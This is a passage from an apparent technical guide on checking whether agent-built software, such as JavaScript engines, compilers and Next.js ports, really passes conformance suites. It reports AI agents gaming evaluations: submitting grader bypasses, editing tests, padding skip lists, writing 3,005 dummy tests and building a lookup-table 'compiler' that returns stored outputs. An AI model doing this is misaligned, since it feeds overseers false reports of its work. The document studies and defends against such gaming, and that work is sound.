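The third step rules out filters that skip tests as well as expected-failure lists. In *we (web engine)*, an experimental browser project that explores Claude's limits, the planned Test262 runner would skip tests of unbuilt features instead of letting them fail. Skipping them is sensible for daily work, but in a rerun they count as not passed.

The pass rate has to be calculated over the whole suite, not just the tests the runner selected. rose-ash's *test262 scoreboard* (April 2026) gave results for a JavaScript implementation that Claude had helped write. rose-ash later published another scoreboard from the same Test262 commit.

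| | Passed | Skipped | Selected | Passes among tests not skipped | Passes among tests selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | 67 | 39 | 327 | 23.3% | 20.5% |
| Later | 162 | 1,597 | 1,897 | 54.0% | 8.5% |

The headline rate and the number of passes both more than doubled, while the share of selected tests that passed fell by more than half. Neither rate describes the whole suite, which has more than 50,000 files. The 162 passes are about 0.3% of those files. A careful reader can work this out from the raw counts on the scoreboards.

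A test total can also shrink because the software fails early. rustnn's *Servo Subtests* compares the browser engine Servo with Chrome on one part of the web platform tests. Servo passed 5,593 of the 11,850 subtests it reported, or 47.2%, but Chrome reported 15,965. Servo probably reported fewer because subtests only appear in the results if the test file runs far enough to register them. Measured against Chrome's total, Servo's pass rate is 35%.

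The unit of counting also matters. In *jsse*, pmatos (2026) presents a JavaScript engine written entirely by an agent and claims that it passes 99,020 of 99,020 "scenarios" from 51,525 test files. Most files count twice, presumably because the engine runs them in both strict and non-strict mode. Anyone can check the claim with one run, starting with whether those files are the whole suite at the commit he used.

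An invented record of a rerun might look like this:

```
suite:       test262, full commit ID, 50,000 tests
runner:      upstream, full commit ID and archive hash
adapter:     evaluator's copy, commit 19f3c2, read by (a person)
code:        agent's branch, commit 7c1e0a
machine:     16 cores, 64 GB, 10 seconds per test
passed:      34,600 of 50,000 (69.2%)
not passed:  15,250 failed, 150 timed out, 0 did not run
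results:     results.json, with its hash
```

### Why restoring the test files is not enough

Restoring the original test files before scoring undoes ordinary edits to them, as it did for Kim and colleagues. But if the submitted code then runs in the same process or container as the program that reports the results, it can still interfere with the tests or the report. Desai and colleagues saw agents attempt this against a grader that had already restored its files. Blocking internet access doesn't help much, because every exploit attempt in their records ran entirely on the local machine.

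The runner should therefore sit outside the container that holds the agent's code. It sends one test to the container, receives the output and determines whether the test passed. The container should have no access to the runner, the stored results or the expected outputs, and the evaluator should delete the container afterwards. Build scripts are also the agent's code, so the build should run in its own container.

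Starting a new container for each of 50,000 tests may take longer than running the tests. One container for every few hundred tests is a reasonable compromise, as long as the runner stays outside the container. If a test behaves differently in a batch than alone, an earlier test has probably left state behind.

### 1,300 long runs with hidden final checks

SWE-Marathon is the best evidence so far on how agents behave when a separate check decides the result. Desai and colleagues ran 13 combinations of agent software and model on all 20 tasks, five times each. The tasks included building a C compiler and porting Kubernetes to Rust. In most tasks, the agent could run visible checks any number of times, but stricter hidden checks decided the result.

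A language model then helped the researchers audit every run. It read the agent's log, the submitted files and the output of the checks, and gave each run a suspicion score.

| Finding | Result |
|---|---|
| Runs with at least one exploit-shaped action, such as probing the checker or reading a solution file | 13.8% |
| Runs that submitted a clear bypass of the checks | 10.2% |
| Submitted bypasses that earned a reward | 0 of 132 |

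Bypass rates varied widely between models. With 200 runs each, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 submitted a bypass in 26.0% of runs, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in 22.0% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 in 0.5%. Newer models may differ. The incentive is clear, because attempted exploits used only 5% to 45% as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) as honest work on the same task.

The result of 0 out of 132 is encouraging, but it doesn't show that a simple rerun would stop every bypass. Each task had its own defences, and before release the team had agents look for ways to cheat and patched 12 exploits they found. Most projects that rerun a public suite will do far less. Desai and colleagues also warn that their rates are lower bounds, because the audit misses exploits that leave no trace, such as code fitted to the visible tests.

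Scoring in SWE-Marathon is all or nothing. One agent's compiler passed 778 of 780 visible tests and got no reward, though someone judging a port would want to know about the 99.7% pass rate. But under partial scoring, some runs that failed the cheating checks still did well, because they had passed or gamed the other tests. The all-or-nothing rule avoids this problem, but a published pass rate needs a separate statement on whether the evaluator found any tampering.

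### Reviewing the adapter

An upstream runner needs an adapter to start a new implementation, and in a port the agent has often written that adapter. Unless somebody reviews or replaces it, the rerun still relies on the agent's code, and every result goes through that code even if it is only 50 lines long.

| Fault in the adapter | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Reports success after a crash | Failures become passes |
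| Reports every error as the same type | Tests that require a particular error pass on any error |
| Retries failed tests | Unreliable code looks reliable |
| Omits a function that the tests need | Correct code fails |
| Tells the implementation which test is running | The code can treat known tests differently |

The fourth fault lowers the score, so it gives an agent no advantage, but it makes the comparison unfair. Some Test262 tests call `$262.createRealm` to get a fresh set of JavaScript's built-in objects. Moddable acknowledges that such tests fail on its engine, XS, a real limit of the engine, which supports only one set per virtual machine. If an adapter left out the function, the same tests would fail even on an engine that could pass them.

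Netlify, a hosting company, shows which upstream tests it has changed by sorting them into three folders in its *Next.js e2e test suite*. The first holds tests that run unmodified, the second holds tests that Netlify has fixed or partly disabled, and the third holds tests that it has disabled because of an incompatibility or bug. Netlify also rewrote the upstream helper tools so that they test its own software. In a pass rate with a fixed denominator, tests in the third folder count as not passed, and tests in the second count as passed only if their original versions pass.

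Two control runs reveal many adapter faults before anyone reads the code. The first runs an established implementation through the same adapter, which should give a score close to the known one. The second runs an empty program, which should score close to zero. Desai and colleagues similarly require that, for each of their tasks, the reference solution passes and an agent that does nothing fails.

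A program that executes nothing and reports success would pass most of Test262. To counter faked results, *js262 faceoff*, an agent benchmark based on JavaScript tests, generates new secret tests each time it scores, and the engine has to compute their output. An evaluator can do something similar with 20 short programs that each print the product of two random numbers and 20 more that must fail.

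After that, a person should read the adapter, copy it to the evaluator's repository and stop accepting the agent's changes to it. If the agent later needs a change, it can request one the same way it would request an exception to the ratchet.

### Comparing the two results test by test

Suppose the agent's runner reports 47,000 passes out of 50,000, as in the earlier example, and the rerun gives 34,600. The gap of 12,400 could have several causes, and the totals can't separate them. The evaluator has to match the two sets of results by test name:

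```
for test in pinned_suite:                    # all 50,000 names
    a = agent_results.get(test, "missing")
    b = rerun_results.get(test, "missing")
    table[a, b] += 1
```

| Agent's runner | Rerun | Tests | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | 34,600 | None, the results agree |
| Expected failure, counted as a pass | Fail | 12,000 | The expected-failure list |
| Pass | Fail | 250 | The agent had edited the tests |
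| Pass | Timeout | 150 | The other machine is slower |
| Fail | Fail | 3,000 | None, the results agree |

The 12,000 are easy to identify because they are on the list. The evaluator finds the 250 by comparing the hash of each test file with that of the upstream version. Some of those edits may have been honest corrections of faulty tests, which affects how the agent is judged but not the pass rate, because that is measured on the upstream suite.

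The evaluator can rerun the 150 timed-out tests with three times the time limit. If they all pass, the code is correct but slow. The published rate should remain 69.2%, with a note that it would be 69.5% with more time. The evaluator should set the time limit before the first rerun, because afterwards everybody will know which limit gives the better number.

A difference in results between machines can come from a real bug. The developer of the MCP project on Hex had two checks fail in a full run of an earlier version, although both scenarios passed when run alone. The cause was a timing bug in the project. After the fix, ten full runs in a row had no failures.

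Matching by name also catches errors that cancel out in the totals. Suppose another 400 tests had failed for the agent but passed in the rerun. The totals would then differ by exactly 12,000, the number of listed failures, and nobody would have a reason to look for edited tests. Requiring a minimum number of passes doesn't replace matching by name either. The Kubernetes task in SWE-Marathon required at least 3,000 passes, and one agent tried to meet the requirement with 3,005 dummy tests, none of which would match a name in the upstream suite.

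Real reports can contain the same kind of gap. Kitesurf (2026) lists 216 of 226 web platform tests (95.6%) as matching expectations, but only 157 (69.5%) as passes. Sixty of the matches are failures, timeouts, errors or skips that the project had expected.

### Cost and timing

A full rerun can take hours if the implementation is slow. In April, rose-ash ran about 1.1 tests a second on a two-core machine. At that speed, 50,000 tests would take more than 12 hours, and 1,000 tests would take about 15 minutes.

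A random sample of 1,000 tests is enough to catch a large discrepancy. If the true pass rate is *p* and the sample has *n* tests, the standard error of the estimate is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For a true rate of 70%, that is √(0.7 × 0.3/1,000), or about 1.5 percentage points, so the estimate will usually fall within 3 points of the true rate. A reported rate of 94% would be 24 points too high, and even a sample of 100 tests, with a standard error of 4.6 points, would reveal the error.

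Samples are worse at finding small numbers of edited tests, but they can still find them. If 250 of 50,000 tests have been edited, a sample of 1,000 contains five of them on average, and the chance of it containing none is below 1%. Comparing results by test name would reveal these edits, but comparing totals wouldn't, because a half-point difference is within the sampling error. If the agent has edited only ten tests, the sample has an 18% chance of including at least one.

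The evaluator should draw a new sample of tests for each rerun, after the agent has committed its code, because an agent can concentrate on the tests in a fixed sample. A fixed sample does work well for feedback during development. When Anthropic's agents built a C compiler, each agent could run a fast check on a random 1% or 10% of the tests, and its selection stayed the same from run to run so that it could recognise regressions.

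For a run of several days, a reasonable schedule would be a full rerun at the start, a rerun of a sample of the tests every day, and another full rerun before anyone merges the work or publishes a figure. The first full rerun can also supply the ratchet's baseline. An unexpected result from a sample is a good reason to do the next full rerun sooner.

### Should the agent see the result?

With a public suite, the agent already has the tests, so hiding their results protects very little. Showing the results can help a lot. The agent that trusted the 34,212 passes from its own loop could have found its mistake in minutes if it had seen a list of the tests where the official results differed. Desai and colleagues gave agents visible checks in most tasks, partly because engineers normally have such feedback and because the instructions might otherwise have to be far too specific.

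There are also reasons to limit how much feedback the agent gets. In the ImpossibleBench experiments, agents cheated slightly more often when they could submit repeatedly and see which tests had failed. An agent that learns which tampering check it set off can also look for a way around that check.

It makes sense to show the agent the names and error messages of failing tests once a day, but not the results of held-out tests, because the agent could use those to work out what the tests contain. Any findings about tampering should go only to a person, and the final rerun should come after the agent has stopped working.

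### When the developer does the rerun

The MCP project on Hex follows much of the procedure. Its evidence file lists the runner's hash, the commands, the completion times and a fingerprint of the source code under test. The developer also reran the suite for the new release instead of carrying over the previous results.

Even so, the developer could describe the 2026 run, which had no expected-failure list, as passing 100% of the scored scenarios (37 of 37), 82% of all scenarios or 84% of the individual checks (161 of 191). The official runner, not the developer, determined which scenarios were scored, but a reader who sees only "37/37" would not know that 30 checks failed.

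The file is correctly labelled as evidence rather than certification, because the same developer wrote the code, supplied the script that starts it and decided which runs to publish. Disclosing the unscored failures and earlier timing bugs makes the file more credible, but it only becomes an independent result when somebody else follows the commands and gets the same numbers.

### Public reruns

Some established software already has public test results. According to web-platform-tests, wpt.fyi archives results collected regularly from a range of browsers. QuickJS-ng's *Test262 Compliance* directs readers to test262.fyi for that JavaScript engine's current results. These sites supply the known scores an evaluator needs for an adapter's first control run.

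Public results and a project's own dashboard can differ even when nobody has manipulated either. Servo (2023) found wpt.fyi very helpful for drilling down from a whole specification to a single subtest, but less convenient for following progress over time, so it built its own dashboard. Servo's *WPT Pass Rates* calculates percentages from "total enabled tests", which leaves disabled tests out of the denominator. A test with subtests gets a score between 0 and 1, depending on how many pass. A site that counted every subtest equally could report a different rate from the same results.

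### Outside checks of agent-built software

New agent-built projects rarely get such a clean comparison. Outsiders have checked several of them, but mostly with different tests from the ones the developers based their claims on.

| Software | Developer's claim | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare's vinext | 94% of the Next.js 16 API surface | 10% to 20% on Next.js' own suite |
| Anthropic's C compiler | 99% of the GCC torture tests | 14 of 101 and 5 of 101 random programs compiled wrongly |
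| Cursor's browser | A browser built from scratch by agents in about a week | It ran, with visible rendering errors |

The widest gap concerns vinext, a replacement for Next.js that one Cloudflare engineer and an AI model built in a week. In *How we rebuilt Next.js with AI in one week*, Faulkner described it as experimental and gave the figure of 94% next to a description of the project's tests, more than 1,700 small ones and 380 in a browser. According to the vinext README, the figure means that about 94% of the Next.js API surface (the functions and settings it offers developers) has "full or partial support", not that 94% of tests pass. Another supporter of the project shortened this to "~94% test coverage of Next 16".

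feedthejim, who works on Next.js, replied that the 94% came from a checklist of 52 items. On the real suite of 13,708 test cases, he put vinext at 13% in development mode, 20% in end-to-end tests and 10% in production mode. He works on the competing product, and his post doesn't explain how he connected vinext to the suite. Some of the tests also concern parts of Next.js that vinext deliberately doesn't copy, such as its build tool. His figures may therefore be too low as a measure of usefulness, but they are much closer to a fixed-denominator rate than the 94%.

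One of vinext's maintainers, southpolesteve, later made a similar criticism in *Systematic audit of Next.js test suite (file-by-file)*. He wrote that the project had started from the features it had built and looked for upstream tests to match. That method missed a test for faulty middleware, the code that handles a request before the page does and often checks whether a user may see the page. In vinext, a middleware file without the expected function let requests through unprotected. He fixed the bug and proposed going through every upstream test directory, with a written reason for each one left out. Running the whole suite would have exposed the bug even if nobody had thought to look for it.

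The 99% reported for Anthropic's C compiler, which 16 copies of Claude wrote for about $20,000, is a real pass rate. *Evaluating Claude’s C Compiler Against GCC* (2026) repeats Anthropic's claim of that score on the torture tests, a suite from the makers of the established compiler GCC. Regehr (2026) tested the compiler with two random C program generators from his research group. He started from a bug report in which the compiler had mistranslated 14 of 101 programs from one generator and 5 of 101 from the other. After OpenAI's Codex fixed 11 bugs, about 200,000 programs from each generator produced no further errors.

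Shape of Code's *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler* (2026) found that the compiler also often accepts programs that the C standard requires it to reject, such as those with two functions of the same name in the same scope. The post suggests adding an existing collection of tests for such errors. None of these checks repeats the torture tests, so they neither confirm nor contradict the 99% pass rate, but they do show how much a high pass rate can leave out.

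Willison gives no pass rate for Cursor's browser. He judged it by looking at a few pages, which he found legible and mostly correct despite a garbled tab title and an enormous plus sign near Google's search button. That was a fair first impression of a new project, but it can't show whether next month's version is better, whereas rerunning the web platform tests could.

### Which of the eight moves re-scoring catches

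| | Move | Does re-scoring catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Adding tests to the skip list | Yes, because every test runs |
| 2 | Adding tests to the expected-failure list | Yes, because a failure counts as a failure |
| 3 | Widening an entry | Yes, for the same reasons |
| 4 | Deleting tests or narrowing which ones the runner finds | Yes, because the tests come from upstream |
| 5 | Weakening a test or its expected output | Yes, if the agent's code can't alter the fresh copy |
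| 6 | Changing the runner or its reporting | Yes, if somebody has also reviewed the adapter |
| 7 | Starting with an inflated list | Yes, because the score doesn't depend on the list |
| 8 | Writing code fitted to the known tests | No, because the rerun uses the same public tests |

A single rerun corrects the score for the first seven moves, but only a checkpoint record shows when they happened.

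## Checking for code fitted to the known tests

The ratchet, the checkpoint record and the rerun all use the upstream tests to measure correctness. Those tests are public, and the agent may have executed them thousands of times over a long run. None of the three checks can detect code that passes those tests but fails on other inputs. To find such code, an evaluator needs inputs the agent hasn't seen, or a way to check how the code gets its answers.

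### Stored answers, partial rules and untested behaviour

Code can pass a whole suite and still be wrong in several ways. These examples are invented:

| Fault | Example in a JavaScript engine | Result on new inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Stored answers | The code recognises a test's input and returns the expected result | Nearly all fail |
| Partial rule | Date code works for the years in the tests but not for earlier ones | Some fail |
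| Untested behaviour | The engine accepts invalid programs that no test contains | They fail only if somebody thinks to try them |

Storing the tests' answers is plainly cheating, but a rule that works for only some inputs may be an agent's best effort. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025), a study of agents on programming-contest problems, counts hardcoded answers as cheating and puts "heuristic solutions" in a grey area. One heuristic solves small inputs properly and returns 0 for every large one, because 0 is usually right. Code can also fail on untested behaviour without any bad intent, since an honest developer who works only from the test suite will miss the same behaviour.

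### SpecBench and its two test suites

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a visible test suite overstates the quality of agents' code. Its 30 tasks range from a JSON parser (about 1,500 lines in the reference version) to an operating-system kernel (about 110,000). For each task, the agent received a written specification, starter code and a visible suite it could run repeatedly. The researchers then scored the agent's code on a held-out suite.

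The visible tests mostly check one feature each, and the held-out tests combine features. In the SQL database task, for example, visible tests cover joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups separately, while a held-out query may need all three. An average task has 59 visible tests and 93 held-out ones. The researchers define the gap as:

gap = visible pass rate − held-out pass rate

The agents passed nearly all the visible tests on most tasks, so the visible pass rate was little help in identifying good implementations. The held-out pass rates varied much more. Weaker models had larger gaps between the two rates, but even the strongest had some. Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, had average gaps of roughly 43 to 48 points across three strategies for choosing the next version to work on. Newer models may do better.

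Gaps also grew with the size of the task. The 90th-percentile gap, which only a tenth of runs exceed, rose by about 27 points (28 in the abstract) for every tenfold increase in the reference version's length. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000. But size explains only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21).

More time didn't reliably reduce the gap, which stayed above zero throughout the runs, and the worst cases often got worse. An earlier version of the study, on code for graphics chips, compared how often agents improved a public speed measure with how often they improved performance in real use. The difference grew from 26.4 points at step 10 to 57.8 at step 100.

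The most extreme case came from the C compiler task. OpenAI's Codex ran the visible test programs through GCC, which was already on the machine, and stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" hashed the source file, looked up the stored output and produced a program that printed it. This passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search program discarded this compiler because the table scored higher on the visible tests.

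### Working out a gap

Zhao and colleagues also tested Anthropic's C compiler, which its developers had built without using SpecBench. It passed 45 of the 46 visible tests (97.8%) and 249 of the 299 held-out ones (83.3%), a gap of 14.5 percentage points.

| Program | Visible | Held-out | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex's table of stored outputs | 97% | 0% | 97 |
| Codex's earlier, real compiler | 53% | 43% | 10 |
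| Anthropic's C compiler | 97.8% | 83.3% | 14.5 |
| An agent's SQL database | 100% | 35% | 65 |

Code can have a small gap and still be poor. Codex's real compiler has a smaller gap than Anthropic's but passes about half as many held-out tests, and a program that does nothing has a gap of zero. An evaluator should therefore publish the held-out pass rate along with the gap.

The 50 held-out failures of Anthropic's compiler also suggest that a gap can come mostly from behaviour the known tests don't cover. The held-out suite has 238 valid programs and 61 invalid ones that a compiler must reject. The researchers say the compiler passed over 97% of tests on valid programs. If that figure covers all 238, at most 7 of them failed, so at least 43 of the 50 failures were invalid programs that the compiler accepted. The GCC torture tests that guided its development contain only valid programs, so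 they don't check whether it rejects invalid ones. *Shape of Code* independently found the same weakness in the compiler.

However, 150 of the 238 valid programs come from those same torture tests, so they weren't new to this compiler. If it passed all 150, it passed 99 of the other 149, or 66%, and the gap is 31 points instead of 14.5. The gap depends heavily on which tests are held out.

### Is the gap cheating or difficulty?

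A query that joins, groups and filters is harder to get right than one that only joins, so an honest but limited agent might do worse on the held-out suite, and part of the gap would be due to difficulty. Zhao and colleagues reply that the held-out tests add no requirements beyond the specification and that each task's reference version passes both suites, so a correct program should have no gap.

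That shows the held-out tests are fair, but not that they are equally easy. The researchers' results partly support the objection. When they added tests of combined features to the visible suite, the gap on the SQL task fell from 35 points to 9, so there the agent had lacked feedback rather than ability. On the C compiler task the gap grew by 25 points, and on several others it barely changed. They conclude that some combinations are hard to implement. They also found few deliberate exploits among the programs they classified, and describe the SQL database's 65-point gap as a natural result of building each feature separately.

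It is safer to read a SpecBench gap as the amount by which visible tests overstate the code's quality, whatever the cause. The paper calls the whole gap "reward hacking", which is too strong.

An evaluator who wants to detect cheating can make the visible and hidden test suites equally hard by splitting one set of tests at random. Gabor and colleagues did this, hiding 30% of each problem's tests, up to 10. On these short problems, honest solutions rarely passed every visible test and then failed a hidden one. This happened four times in 435 attempts at problems with sound tests, and each time the solution failed only one hidden test.

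Even with a random split, three of Claude's heuristic solutions passed all the visible and hidden tests, because both groups came from the same incomplete set. It is usually too late to split a public conformance suite anyway, since the agent can download every test.

### A private set of new tests

Someone other than the agent can write new tests from the text of the standard and keep them outside the agent's reach. Areas where the port passes nearly everything are a sensible place to start, because fitted code would show up most clearly there. If the port passes 98% of the upstream date tests and its code isn't fitted to them, it should fail about two of 100 new tests of similar difficulty. Eight or more failures would happen by chance only about once in 1,000 attempts. At ten minutes per test, writing and checking all 100 would take a person about 17 hours.

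Having an agent write the tests takes much less work, but it will miss many faults. *TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to write complete test suites for 165 programs from their specifications, then ran the suites on copies of the programs, each altered to break one requirement.

| Model | Faulty copies detected | Tests that a correct program passes | Cost per program | Time |
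|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.5% | 96.1% | $10.56 | 37 minutes |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50.1% | 94.3% | $2.18 | 12 minutes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.7% | 94.4% | $0.89 | 8 minutes |

Letting the agents run the correct program while they wrote the tests didn't improve detection. Their test suites were often too small or missed combinations of inputs. In one example, a command had to accept several files, and the faulty copy ignored the second. Sol's test used only one file, so it missed the fault.

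These results probably understate how well such tests would detect stored answers. The researchers deliberately made each fault narrow, whereas a lookup table fails nearly every new input. A missing special case in a date rule is much more like their faults, and an agent-written suite might easily miss it. Scores also tended to be lower for longer specifications, so tests for a standard as large as JavaScript's may do worse. About 4% to 6% of these models' tests were wrong, so the evaluator should run every new test on an established implementation and investigate any that fail.

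A private set also wears out if the agent sees its failures, so the evaluator needs a fresh set for the final judgement.

Reading the code is a useful supplement. Gabor and colleagues found that hidden tests added little to a language-model judge that read each solution, and two of the judges made no mistakes on problems with sound tests. But the sample had only 12 confirmed cases, all in short programs. Monitors in the ImpossibleBench experiments caught 86% to 89% of cheating on short problems but much less on larger ones. It makes more sense to give a judge specific things to look for in a million-line port, such as test names, long tables of constants or hashes of input files.

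### Upstream tests with changed inputs

An evaluator can get many new tests quickly by changing the old ones. In this invented example, the variant checks the same rule with different text:

```
upstream:  "abcabc".lastIndexOf("c") === 5
variant:   "wxyzwx".lastIndexOf("w") === 4
```

Code that searches the text passes both. Code that returns 5 whenever it receives "abcabc" passes only the first.

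Changes such as renaming variables or adding a comment are the easiest to make, because they don't alter the expected result. A single added comment would probably have defeated Codex's lookup table by changing the hash of the source file, but a table that ignored comments and spacing would still work. Changing the values as well is a stronger check. The evaluator can get the new expected results by running the variants on an established implementation.

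*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) applies the renaming idea to logic puzzles in which a model must find the rule that makes some trains eastbound. The model can give a real rule, such as that the train has a red car, or a shortcut that lists the eastbound trains by name. Both pass the original check, but only the real rule still works when the trains get new names and keep their colours.

Variants avoid most of the difficulty problem, because each is about as hard as its original. The evaluator takes 1,000 upstream tests that the port passes, makes one variant of each and inspects every variant that fails. If 0.5% of the port's passes depend on stored answers, a sample of this size will almost certainly include at least one of them. Some variants will fail for other reasons, such as a test checking the exact text of a function that the script has renamed. Running the variants on an established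 engine first removes most of these.

Most of the effort goes into writing the script that makes the changes, because running 1,000 variants takes only minutes. Variants can also expose many partial rules if the new values go beyond the range of the old ones. They can't find behaviour that the suite never tests, because they cover the same subjects as the original tests.

### Switching off the code that should do the work

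The suite may also fail to check where the tested behaviour comes from. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked two agents to rebuild a data table from one web framework as a reusable library in another. The 222 tests ran on a demonstration page because a table's behaviour is visible only on a page.

In six runs without access to the tests, the agents built real but incomplete libraries, which passed 148 to 189 tests. In another 12 runs, the agents could run the tests but not read them, and 11 of these runs passed 221 or 222. But in seven of those 11, the demonstration page did some of the library's work, and the library's own code for that work was unused or missing. The tests were valid and the page worked, but nobody could reuse those parts of the library.

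The researchers confirmed this by switching off parts of the library and rerunning the tests. With the library's resizing code disabled, all 29 column-resizing tests still passed in one run. In another run, where the page used the library properly, 12 of the 29 failed.

The same check works on a port. If the evaluator disables the part of a compiler that translates arithmetic, tests that need arithmetic should fail. If they still pass, the answers come from somewhere else. The check requires one build and a partial rerun for each component, and someone who knows the code well enough to choose what to disable. It would expose a lookup table but not a partial rule, because a partial rule does produce the answers.

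### Ladybird and comparison with a trusted implementation

If a trusted implementation exists, you can turn any input into a test by running it through both programs and comparing the outputs. Nobody has to write down the expected result.

When new code is a translation of old code, their intermediate outputs can be compared as well as their final results. In February 2026, the Ladybird browser adopted a Rust translation of its JavaScript engine's C++ front end. The front end turns JavaScript into a syntax tree and then into bytecode, the simple instructions that the rest of the engine executes. Kling (2026, *Ladybird adopts Rust, with help from AI*) required the two versions to produce byte-for-byte identical trees and bytecode.

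| Tests | Number | Regressions |
|---|---|---|
| Test262 | 52,898 | 0 |
| Ladybird's own tests | 12,461 | 0 |

Comparing bytecode is much stricter than requiring the same pass rate, because a test may check one number at the end of a program, while the comparison covers every instruction the front end produces for it. The new version must also produce the same bytecode for tests the old engine fails.

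Matching on known tests still can't rule out stored answers, since an agent could in principle store the bytecode too. Kling's other check is better at this because it uses code from live websites, which no test suite contains. He browsed the web with both versions running side by side and compared their output for every piece of JavaScript they received. He doesn't say how many pages he visited, and he reported all the results himself.

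The method requires the project to keep both versions working during the comparison, and the new version inherits the old one's bugs. Kling acknowledges that the Rust code reads like translated C++, because it copies details such as how the old compiler assigns registers (its temporary storage slots). He plans to simplify it once the team is ready to retire the C++ version. In addition to the comparison, he had several models review the code. Ladybird has since enabled the Rust version by default on all platforms. Willison thinks that being able to compare with a trusted implementation makes working with coding agents much less risky.

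A new implementation rarely has the same internal format as an old one, so the evaluator can usually compare only final results and has to choose the inputs more carefully. Random program generators can supply them, as in Regehr's tests of Anthropic's C compiler. One of his generators, YARPGen, predicts what each program should print. With the other, Csmith, the evaluator has to compare the output with that of a second compiler or another mode of the same one. Regehr notes that the compiler could easily have been too specialised for its original tests to handle C more generally, but the small number of fixes it needed suggests that it wasn't.

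Building such a generator takes a lot of work. Italiano (2025) points out that each language needs its own, which experts must update as the language changes, and that Csmith alone has well over 40,000 lines of handwritten code. For ordinary programs, *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) used an easier method, in which agents tried many inputs on an existing program and turned its behaviour into tests. An evaluator can do the same with an established implementation, or collect real programs that people use.

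When the two implementations disagree, someone has to read the standard, because the trusted one may be wrong or the standard may allow both results. A third implementation helps decide which disagreements to check first.

### Does a shrink-only rule encourage fitted code?

A shrink-only rule might encourage an agent to fit code to the known tests. An agent that breaks a test and can't add it to the list has to fix the code, ask for an exception or make the test pass some other way. Writing special code for that one test may be the quickest option, and token counts from Desai and colleagues suggest that it can save many tokens. Tests already on the list create less pressure because they can keep failing without blocking a merge, but an agent with a target pass rate still has a reason to fit code to them.

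None of the studies here compared the same agents with and without a ratchet, so the evidence is indirect. In the ImpossibleBench experiments, read-only tests didn't stop agents from writing special cases. Zhong and colleagues give an example from Claude Sonnet 3.7, which counted the calls to a function so that the function could return a different answer the second time. This shows that agents can still write fitted code when they can't edit the tests, but it doesn't show that they write more of it.

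Models seem more likely to hardcode answers when the tests are faulty. Gabor and colleagues found nine problems whose tests rejected correct answers or broke the problem's own rules. Codex hardcoded answers on four of the nine, compared with about 1 in 145 problems with sound tests. Claude did so on three of the nine and Gemini on two. Under a ratchet, this matters mainly for faulty tests that once passed by accident, because the baseline already lists the others as expected failures.

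Other evidence suggests that agents don't simply switch to another way of cheating when one is blocked. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), stricter limits on file access and a better-protected evaluation cut the rate of exploits from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the success rate hardly changed (83.2% and 82.8%). If agents had replaced every blocked exploit with another that the benchmark could detect, the exploit rate would have stayed the same. But these tasks were short, and exploits rose sharply when a task had five steps instead of four, so the result may not hold for runs lasting several days.

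A shrink-only rule can also protect fitted code after it has been merged. In SpecBench's C compiler task, replacing Codex's lookup table with its earlier, real compiler would have reduced the number of visible tests passed from about 45 of 46 to about 24. The rule would count the difference as about 20 regressions and reject the better program. When a person confirms that code is fitted to the tests, the project should remove it in a separate change and put the affected tests back on the expected-failure list, even if they exceed the usual limit on exceptions.
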